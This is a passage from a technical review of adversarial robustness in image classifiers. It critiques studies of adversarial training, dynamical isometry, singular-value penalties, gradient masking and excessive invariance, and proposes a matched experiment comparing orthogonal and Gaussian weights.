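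They chose the value 160 after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the theory does not predict it. The experiments therefore support the predicted trade-off between width and depth better than the predicted time of failure. They also used Adam, which rescales each weight's update, so training time does not correspond directly to $t$. They stopped training whenever accuracy had not improved for 200 steps, so some of the networks that failed may have started learning later.

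The failures may also occur because making all outputs alike can lower the total loss a great deal before the network has learned anything about digits. A network that gives the same output for every image has an adversarial loss of zero and a cross-entropy of 2.30. In an untrained network, the adversarial loss for a single output is already about 2.2 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 6.7 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Greater width would help here too, since it slows the shrinkage and gives the classification loss more time to take effect.

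### Capacity and the role of width

Kumano and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity. They measure capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, $w^TFw$, where $w$ lists all the weights and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix for one input. For a critical plain network without biases, they find an expected value of

$$LK\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon\alpha\beta L}{N}\,t\Big).$$

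By this measure, a greater depth $L$ raises the initial capacity but makes it fall faster, at a rate proportional to $L^2/N$, where $N$ is the width. The paper therefore recommends increasing the width in proportion to the square of the depth.

The Fisher–Rao norm is a questionable measure of capacity here. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all $L$ weight matrices by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, so $w^TFw$ is exactly $L^2$ times the squared length of the output. (The formula above has $L$ instead of $L^2$ because it treats the contributions of different weights as uncorrelated.) The decline therefore shows that the outputs are getting smaller, which does not by itself limit what the network can learn.

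Fully trained networks give stronger evidence that width matters. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of residual networks after 200 passes through the data. The attack is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The networks in each pair of rows have the same number of trainable weights.

| Width | Layers | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 45.8 | 33.1 |
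| 125 | 20 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
| 250 | 20 | 48.1 | 34.0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 89.8 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 20 | 73.4 | 50.8 |

At a fixed width, depth made little difference. Vanishing gradients cannot explain the wide networks' advantage, because all these networks have skip connections. The advantage may be specific to fully connected networks on simple images, since Kumano and colleagues cite an earlier study of WideResNets on CIFAR-10 in which extra width did not necessarily improve robustness.

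In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues argue that a designer cannot reduce adversarial risk while keeping the network both trainable and expressive, because random weights small enough to weaken the attack also make the signal fade. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues described the same conflict. Kumano and colleagues show this for the input matrix and conclude that the hidden weights and the output matrix behave similarly. The argument covers only the scale of random weights, not what a network can learn by changing their directions.

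### Would an isometric network fail in the same way?

The theorems cover networks with Gaussian weights and ReLU-like activation functions. These networks can be critical, but at constant width they are far from isometric. For general activation functions, Kumano and colleagues give only an exponentially loose bound and an argument that requires the signal variance to be the same in every layer. They acknowledge that this assumption fails in the setting of their theorem on shrinking weights.

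A tanh network has some protection against shrinking weights. If adversarial training lowers $\sigma_w^2$ from 1.05 to 1 in the 200-layer orthogonal network with $q^* = 0.025$, and the biases stay the same, the signals shrink too. This moves the neurons toward the steepest part of tanh, where the larger slopes partly make up for the smaller weights. The mean squared singular value falls from one to about 0.07. In a critical ReLU network of the same depth, an equal percentage reduction in $\sigma_w^2$ brings it below 0.0001, because the slopes of ReLU do not depend on the size of the signal. Once $\sigma_w^2$ is below one, the slopes of tanh can no longer make up for the smaller weights, because they never exceed one. An isometric tanh network might therefore fail later than a ReLU network, but the experiments on MNIST did not include one.

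Layers that stay exactly orthogonal throughout training, like those of LipNeXt, cannot shrink. In a network of such layers, adversarial training could change only which input directions affect the scores, apart from any scaling in the last layer.

The theory also averages over random networks of infinite width, which hides differences between inputs. *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) points out that in finite networks, small changes to some inputs can grow rapidly even when the average growth rate over all inputs is zero.

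### A penalty on the largest singular value

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, connected adversarial training to the Jacobian's singular values without assuming random weights. Their argument considers a PGD attack designed to change the outputs as much as possible. Each step multiplies the current perturbation $v$ by $J$ and then by $J^T$, giving $J^TJv$. Repeating this is power iteration, which finds the direction that $J$ stretches most.

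They proved that for $\ell_2$ attacks, adversarial training is equivalent to adding the largest singular value of $J$ at each training input to the loss. For other norms, the penalty is the corresponding operator norm, the largest output change per unit of input change. The equivalence requires that

- the attack uses the size of the output change as its loss;
- the network is linear throughout the permitted neighborhood;
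- the attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step forgets the previous perturbation.

Roth and colleagues tested this connection on seven-layer convolutional networks with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10. They computed all the singular values of the Jacobian from the input to the last hidden layer, at 200 test images and at adversarial versions of them. Adversarial training lowered the singular values considerably. Penalizing the largest singular value at the training images had much the same effect, and it made networks as robust to a ten-step attack as adversarial training did at equal clean accuracy. The adversarial perturbations also lined up closely with the directions that the Jacobian stretches most.

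Penalizing the largest singular value of each weight matrix instead barely changed the spectrum and gave little robustness. Roth and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a bound covering all inputs is loose. Batch normalization may also have contributed, because it cancels the scale of the preceding weights. For the same reason, the shrinkage that Kumano and colleagues describe may do little harm in normalized networks.

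Both methods also made the networks much more linear near the test images, over distances about as large as the perturbations used in training. The networks' linear regions did not grow around random points far from the data. Adversarial training therefore controls the Jacobian only near the data. Like the penalty of Jakubovitz and Giryes, it does nothing to raise small singular values.

### More recent measurements

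Roth and colleagues argued that penalizing the gradient of the loss protects poorly against iterative attacks, because a single gradient is a poor approximation to the direction the network stretches most. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), however, reports that robust ImageNet models had much smaller input gradients than ordinary ones, and that penalizing only the size of the gradient at unperturbed images gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness. This worked well for networks with smooth activation functions, where the gradient at an image is a better guide to the loss at nearby images.

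Newer measurements confirm that a few directions can account for much of an attack's effect. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) found that, in networks with 784 inputs, a seven-dimensional subspace contains much of the adversarial perturbation. Removing that part eliminated about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, while removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace made almost no difference.

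However, the direction a network stretches most is not always the one that increases its error most. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) found that these directions were far apart in networks that imitate numerical solvers for physical equations. A perturbation that strongly affects such a network also affects the true solution in nearly the same way, so the error need not grow much.

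*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which networks were easier to fool when a few large singular values dominated their weight matrices. Adversarial training did not remove this disadvantage. For example, a matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10. If only four are nonzero and they are equal, the same norm makes each of them 5, and an attacker can exploit those four directions. The mean-field theory follows the variance of the weights, which cannot reveal this problem because it depends only on the Frobenius norm.

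### Recognizing and avoiding the failure

A network that fails under adversarial training typically stays near chance accuracy on the training data, although it learns normally on clean images. Comparing the gradient lengths at the first and last layers can help find the cause. If the ratio of first-layer to last-layer gradient length falls by orders of magnitude while the weights shrink, the network has entered the vanishing-gradient phase. If the ratio stays stable but the output scores hardly differ between images, the network has probably learned to give the same answer for every image.

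*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proved that for linear classifiers, when the perturbation size $\epsilon$ is above a certain value, setting all weights to zero minimizes the adversarial loss, so the best classifier gives every input the same answer. In the paper's experiments with deep networks, a large $\epsilon$ made it harder for training to leave the region around the initial weights, and some networks ended up as constant classifiers. The paper also showed that the weight gradients can change abruptly, because a tiny change in the weights can change which perturbation is most damaging.

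Skip connections and greater width help against vanishing gradients, but they do not always make adversarial training work at large perturbations. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that training stalled at large $\epsilon$ even in a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a convolutional network stalled above an $\epsilon$ of about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimizer, learning rate or the usual initialization did not help.

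Gradually increasing $\epsilon$ helped. Shaeiri and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.4 during training on MNIST and reached 91 percent accuracy against attacks of size 0.4 and 98 percent on clean images. Training first at 0.3 and then for five passes at 0.4 gave 90 percent against the same attacks, compared with 15 percent for a network trained only at 0.3. Starting from a network trained only on clean images did not work. On CIFAR-10, raising $\epsilon$ from 8/255 to 16/255 increased accuracy against attacks of size 16/255 from 18 to 32 percent but reduced clean accuracy from 87 to 75 percent.

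Liu and colleagues also got better robust accuracy by starting with a small $\epsilon$ and then varying it in cycles, and the results depended less on the learning rate. In the mean-field theory, the weights shrink at a rate proportional to $\epsilon$, so a small initial $\epsilon$ slows the shrinkage while the network learns its first useful features.

The choice of loss also matters. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that with $\epsilon = 64/255$, the standard method failed to converge, while TRADES reached about 50 percent training accuracy. TRADES has a separate loss on clean images, which gives the network a more stable gradient.

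## Testing whether isometry itself made a network more robust

No published study seems to have trained networks that differ only in the spread of their singular values and then compared their robustness to adversarial attacks. The closest experiments either add an isometry penalty during training or change the initial weights in ways that also change their scale. Robustness differed greatly in these experiments, but isometry may not be the cause.

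### Penalties that favor isometry

Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, trained tanh networks with four layers of 100 neurons to classify MNIST digits while preserving distances between images of the same class. Their loss adds to the cross-entropy the term

$$\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{\text{same class}}\big(\|x_i-x_j\|-\|\Phi(x_i)-\Phi(x_j)\|\big)^2,$$

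where $\Phi(x)$ is the network's last hidden representation of $x$, $N$ is the batch size and $\beta$ sets the strength. The sum leaves out pairs from different classes, so the network can still move the classes apart.

Robustness to the fast gradient sign method and to ten-step PGD rose markedly with $\beta$. Clean accuracy fell from 97.0 percent without the penalty to 95.9 at $\beta = 1$ and 88.2 at $\beta = 10$. The journal version, *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* (Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød, 2025), reports attack results only for the fast gradient sign method and finds no loss of clean accuracy on MNIST up to $\beta = 1$. It also tests CIFAR-10, applying the penalty to three new layers on top of a pretrained convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, $\beta = 10$ reduced clean accuracy from 84.8 to 25.4 percent.

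This penalty differs from dynamical isometry. A batch of 100 digits has about ten from each class, so the penalty constrains roughly 450 distances between whole images of the same class, and none of these constraints directly limits how much the network responds to a small change in the pixels. On toy data, the trained map was isometric everywhere except around the class boundaries, which an attack has to cross. Beshkov and colleagues say the network became more robust because an isometry cannot stretch distances. But in their toy example of two linked rings, ordinary training pulled points of the same class together, so the penalty made the network respond more to differences within a class.

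The attack results also provide little evidence about robustness. The experiments ran PGD with a fixed $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 and varied the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.1, but ten steps of 0.05 or more can turn the whole image mid-gray, which leaves any classifier guessing. Accuracy well above 10 percent at those larger step sizes would mean that the attack had failed. The paper's derivation also includes the isometry term in the gradient that the attack follows. If the experiments did too, a larger $\beta$ would have made the attack focus more on changing distances and less on changing the class.

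Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*, penalized the Jacobian itself. They measured changes in the output probabilities by the Fisher–Rao distance, which gives more weight to a change in a probability near zero than to the same change near one half. With ten classes, the Jacobian measured this way has at most nine nonzero singular values. The penalty pushes all nine toward $\delta/\epsilon$, and so pushes the network toward isometry up to a scale that depends on $\delta$. Here $\epsilon$ is the radius the designer wants to protect, and $\delta$ is the distance from the predicted probabilities to the nearest probabilities that would change the predicted class.

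The experiments used the distance to the uniform distribution in place of $\delta$, which is easier to compute but larger. For a fully confident prediction, this distance is 2.50, while the nearest class boundary is 1.57 away. The target in the MNIST experiments was $\epsilon = 5.6$, but a network that met it exactly would be safe, to first order, only up to a radius of 3.5.

Under a 40-step PGD attack on MNIST, the regularized network's accuracy fell to 50 percent at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4, compared with 0.325 for an adversarially trained network and 0.2 for an ordinary one. Because 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.4, raising the limit further could not strengthen the attack. AutoAttack reduced accuracy far more. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. It reverses the two radii printed in the paper, which must be a mistake there, because an $\ell_\infty$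 change of 1.5 could turn any image into any other.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ radius 1.5 | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0 | 35.7 | 10.4 |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's norm | 99.0 | 38.7 | 13.3 |
| Partial isometry | 96.5 | 43.4 | 22.2 |
| Adversarial training | 99.0 | 73.3 | 95.4 |

The middle two rows are the closest existing comparison between making the singular values equal and making them small. Partial isometry did better by 5 and 9 points but lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. A stronger penalty on the norm might also have increased robustness and reduced clean accuracy. Shi-Garrier and colleagues don't report the trained networks' singular values, so we don't know how isometric the networks became.

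On CIFAR-10, the network regularized for partial isometry kept 39.7 percent accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while the other defenses without adversarial training kept at most 4.1 percent. But the adversarial images came from a different, unprotected network. The regularized network's accuracy was almost the same at 4/255 (40.2 percent), so it may have been vulnerable to different perturbations from those that fooled the source network. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 76.9 percent, 16 points below the ordinary network's.

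### Sensitivity, depth and initial weights

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) tested whether the growth of a perturbation through the layers predicts vulnerability. The susceptibility ratio is the root-mean-square change in the output divided by the root-mean-square change in the input, under a five-step attack designed to change the output as much as possible. The table shows this ratio for convolutional networks with batch normalization and 32 channels, before and after training on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. The untrained networks received random noise as input.

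| Layers | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 579 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

Before training, the ratio grows by about 18 percent per layer between 2 and 32 layers, close to the 21 percent that the mean-field theory of batch normalization predicts for wide ReLU networks. Training makes the ratio much larger and much less dependent on depth.

At a perturbation size of 0.01, the ratio had a correlation of −0.911 with accuracy under attack. Kent used only images that every trained network classified correctly, so the networks did not differ in clean accuracy on them. Still, the correlation is not evidence about isometry, because the ratio measures only the strongest stretching, and depth varied with the ratio. The ratio also depends on the number of inputs and outputs. With 224-pixel color images as input and 101 scores as output, a network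 whose nonzero singular values all equal one would have a ratio of about 39.

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing initialization in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*. They varied the initial weights and attacked the trained networks. Most of their tests used two-layer graph networks, which classify each document in a citation network from its own features and those of its neighbors. The attacker could change 10 to 40 percent of the links. Larger initial weights made the attacks more successful whether the weights were Gaussian, uniform or orthogonal. With Gaussian weights, the difference was 5 to 15 percent when the attacker could change the most links.

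Multiplying an orthogonal matrix by a constant keeps its singular values equal to each other. The relative spread of the initial weights' singular values therefore stayed at zero in the orthogonal tests, while robustness changed. This is good evidence that the initial scale matters, but the tests don't show whether isometry does.

Ennadir and colleagues also compared orthogonal, uniform, Kaiming and Xavier weights in a network trained on MNIST. Clean accuracy was similar, but under 100 steps of PGD with $\epsilon = 0.1$, accuracy differed by about 60 points between the best and worst schemes. The schemes also differ in scale. In a square layer, Xavier and unscaled orthogonal weights have the same variance, and Kaiming weights, which are critical for ReLU, have twice as much. Each PGD step was as large as the total change allowed, so the search was crude.

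Their theory does not settle the question either. Their upper bound on the output change grows with the initial weights, but it also contains a factor of $2^t$ for each layer, where $t$ is the number of passes through the data. After the 300 passes of the graph experiments, this factor is about $10^{90}$. They point out that a small learning rate would tighten the bound.

Initial weights can affect a trained network because training leaves part of them unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies networks trained on data that lies in a linear subspace. Training never changes the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace, so the network can keep its initial sensitivity to changes in those directions, which an attacker can exploit. Smaller initial weights lower an upper bound on this sensitivity.

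Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found something similar when they differentiated the trained weights with respect to the initial ones. Many singular values of the resulting matrix were extremely close to one, so changes to the initial weights in the corresponding directions survived training almost intact. These changes had almost no effect on outputs for data like the training data but did affect outputs for data far from it. An isometric initialization might therefore leave slopes of order one in directions the data never use, where smaller initial weights would leave smaller slopes.

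### What else changes along with isometry

The scale of the scores is the easiest difference to correct for. It changes the susceptibility ratio but not the decisions. Dividing the margin by the length of its gradient gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, which doesn't depend on the scale. If the scores are multiplied by 10, a margin of 0.4 becomes 4 and a gradient length of 1.4 becomes 14, but the estimate stays at about 0.29.

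Isometry also affects the Lipschitz constant, because making the singular values more equal lowers the largest one when their mean square is fixed. Any gain in robustness could come from this lower maximum alone, and a network with the same largest singular value but many small ones might be just as robust. A comparison has to include such a network to show that equality matters.

Clean accuracy limits accuracy under attack, and a penalty that lowers clean accuracy may leave the network correct only on images that are easy to defend. Accuracy under attack also depends on training length. In the graph experiments of Ennadir and colleagues, it rose, peaked and then fell with training, while clean accuracy leveled off. Isometric networks usually learn faster, so after the same number of steps they may be past this peak before other networks reach it.

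Differences in architecture can hide the effect of isometry or produce a similar one. A ReLU network of constant width cannot be isometric, so comparing it with an isometric tanh network also changes the activation function. Skip connections matter a lot too. Kent found susceptibility ratios between 781 and 893 for trained residual networks with 18 to 152 layers, a far smaller range than in the plain networks.

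### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a gradient-based attack fails because it gets a poor gradient, even though adversarial examples are close by. For the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the input is $J^T(p-y)$, where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities and $y$ is one for the correct class and zero elsewhere. This gradient can vanish because $J^T$ shrinks the error $p-y$ or because the error is already close to zero. In single precision, every entry of $p-y$ rounds to zero when the margin exceeds about 104, so the attack gets a gradient of zero.

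*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) showed how misleading this can be. Under a PGD attack at $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, an ordinary 18-layer ResNet had 0 percent accuracy, while one with binary weights had 27.0 percent. A 16-layer VGG network with binary weights and activations seemed to have 78.0 percent, but this fell to 59.3 percent when the attack used 20 random starting points. When Gupta and Ajanthan multiplied all the scores by a constant before computing the loss, which leaves every decision unchanged, the attack succeeded almost every time.

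One of their methods sets this constant so that the mean singular value of the Jacobian is one, which they justify by dynamical isometry. But a single constant cannot make unequal singular values equal, so the success of the rescaled attack suggests that the masking came mainly from the overall scale of the scores rather than the spread of the singular values.

Gradient masking could bias a test against isometry. An isometric Jacobian preserves the length of the error signal as it is backpropagated to the input, so the attacker gets a clear gradient. In a badly conditioned network, the gradient may vanish, or it may change direction so quickly that it is useful only over a tiny distance. A weak attack can therefore make such a network look more robust than an isometric one even when it isn't.

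Gupta and Ajanthan tested for gradient masking using checks from a 2018 study by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Without masking, more attack steps should do more damage, a larger permitted change should lower accuracy, and adversarial images made on another network should not work better than a direct attack. The binary networks passed the second check but failed the first and third, so passing one check is not enough to rule out masking.

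Two other checks for masking are attacking the difference between two scores, which cannot saturate as the softmax does, and using gradient-free attacks, which only query the network's outputs. AutoAttack includes both. In the partial-isometry experiments, accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Masking could explain part of that drop, but the ordinary network's accuracy fell too, so the PGD attack was probably just weak.

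Gradient masking does not affect a certified bound, because the bound does not depend on an attack. The fraction of images still classified correctly under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. If the two are close, masking cannot have inflated the upper limit by much. For an unconstrained deep network, though, certified accuracy may be near zero, which is too low to show whether masking inflated the result.

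### Excessive invariance

A classifier can also fail by keeping the same output when an input's true class changes. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example. For instance, someone might alter a 3 until people read it as an 8, while the network still classifies it as a 3.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, so that no information about the image could be lost before the class scores. It made errors on 29.5 percent of ImageNet images, about as many as a 19-layer VGG network (28.7 percent). The last layer has as many outputs as the image has pixel values, but only 1,000 of them serve as class scores. They took these 1,000 scores from one image and all the other outputs from a second image, and ran the network backward. The resulting picture looked like the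 second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack gave similar results on an ordinary 152-layer ResNet.

Making a network robust to small perturbations can worsen this fault. In the extreme case, a network gives every input the same answer, so no perturbation can change its output. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a more realistic example, an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Most small changes to an image don't affect its output, but it also misses a digit drawn in dark gray on black, because rounding turns the whole image black.

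They then tested robust MNIST classifiers. For each test digit, their algorithm searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts, rotations and other simple distortions, and changed the test digit to resemble it. Forty people judged the results. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, people saw a different digit in 21 percent of cases, and the robust classifiers agreed with them on less than 5 percent of those. When the algorithm could instead change a small number of pixels (about 26 on average) by any amount, people saw a different digit in 55 percent of cases, and the classifiers agreed with them on less than 58 percent of those. Classifiers trained for robustness were more vulnerable to these attacks than undefended ones.

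A certificate gives no protection here. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports examples inside the certified radius of MNIST classifiers for which people chose a different class. The classifier's prediction stayed the same, as the certificate guaranteed, and was therefore wrong. The paper predicts the same conflict on harder tasks once classifiers there become robust enough to show it.

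Jacobsen and colleagues note in their 2019 paper that a linear classifier's largest singular value governs its response to perturbations, while its smallest singular value and the directions it maps to zero govern its invariance. Isometry rules out both large and small singular values in the hidden layers, but the invertible network shows that preserving information there is not enough to prevent invariance. Isometric hidden layers pass every small change to the last layer at its original size, and the last layer then discards all but a few directions.

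A lower limit on the nonzero singular values of the scores' Jacobian doesn't solve this either. If all ten equal one in an MNIST classifier, the scores respond fully to ten input directions at each image and not at all to the other 774. Isometry doesn't ensure that these ten are the directions that turn a 3 into an 8.

Preserving information can still help if training uses it. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) propose training a second classifier to predict the class from the outputs other than the scores, while training the network to make this classifier fail. This pushes class information into the scores. The method needs invertible hidden layers, which dynamical isometry alone does not guarantee. MaxMin layers, for example, can be isometric without being invertible.

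### A matched experiment

A direct test would compare orthogonal and Gaussian weights in otherwise identical tanh networks, at several values of $q^*$ along the critical curve. The table gives the predicted variance of the squared singular values for 50 hidden layers of equal width. All six networks have $\chi = 1$, and $q^*$ increases from top to bottom.

| $\sigma_w^2$ | Orthogonal weights | Gaussian weights |
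|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 1.18 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 24 | 74 |

A larger $q^*$ also makes the network more nonlinear, so comparing columns isolates the effect of isometry much better than comparing rows. If isometry improves robustness, orthogonal weights should have a large advantage in the first row and a much smaller one in the last.

Intermediate spreads would make the test more convincing. One can build a weight matrix by placing a diagonal matrix between two random orthogonal matrices. The squared diagonal entries have a mean of $\sigma_w^2$ and an adjustable relative variance $v$, which adds $50v$ to the variance in the first column. Robustness should then change gradually with $v$ while $\chi$, $q^*$ and the activation function stay fixed.

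The rest of the procedure should remove the other differences:

1. Choose the best learning rate for each network by clean accuracy alone, and repeat the training with many random initializations.
2. Save the networks throughout training, then compare them both at equal clean accuracy and after equal numbers of steps.
3. Measure the singular values before and after training, separately for the hidden layers and the class scores.
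4. Report margins divided by the length of their gradients.
5. Attack at several $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii, on images that all the networks classify correctly, with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

The spectrum must be measured again after training. Vock and Meisel found that ordinary training made their networks supercritical from each of four common initializations, so an initial difference may not last. The experiment also needs networks that stay near isometry, either through an orthogonality penalty or by design, like the gradient-norm-preserving networks of *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*. Another group, with a penalty on only the largest singular value, would show whether a lower limit on the singular values adds any robustness.

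Attacking the networks before training would also help check the experiment. The theory of random networks predicts an attack distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ for both kinds of weights, so a clear difference then would point to a flaw in the attack or in the matching.

| Result after training | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal networks resist larger perturbations at equal accuracy, mainly when $\sigma_w^2$ is small | Isometry improves robustness |
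| They do so only after equal numbers of steps | The benefit comes from faster training |
| Robustness depends on $\sigma_w^2$ but not on the type of weights | Nonlinearity matters more than isometry |
| The spectra still differ, but robustness does not | The spread of singular values has little effect |
| Neither the spectra nor robustness differs | Training erases the initial difference, so only the networks held near isometry can answer the question |
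| A penalty on the largest singular value works as well as isometry | The upper limit is enough |
| Gaussian networks look safer only under gradient-based attacks | Gradient masking |

If orthogonal networks do prove more robust, a further test should check for excessive invariance, where a network's prediction stays the same even though the true class has changed. A suitable task is to classify points on two concentric spheres, where a point's distance from the center determines its true class. Jacobsen and colleagues trained an invertible network to 100 percent accuracy on such a task, with radii of 1 and 10, but could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions. An isometric network that resisted small perturbations but made the same mistake would still be vulnerable to larger changes that alter the true class.
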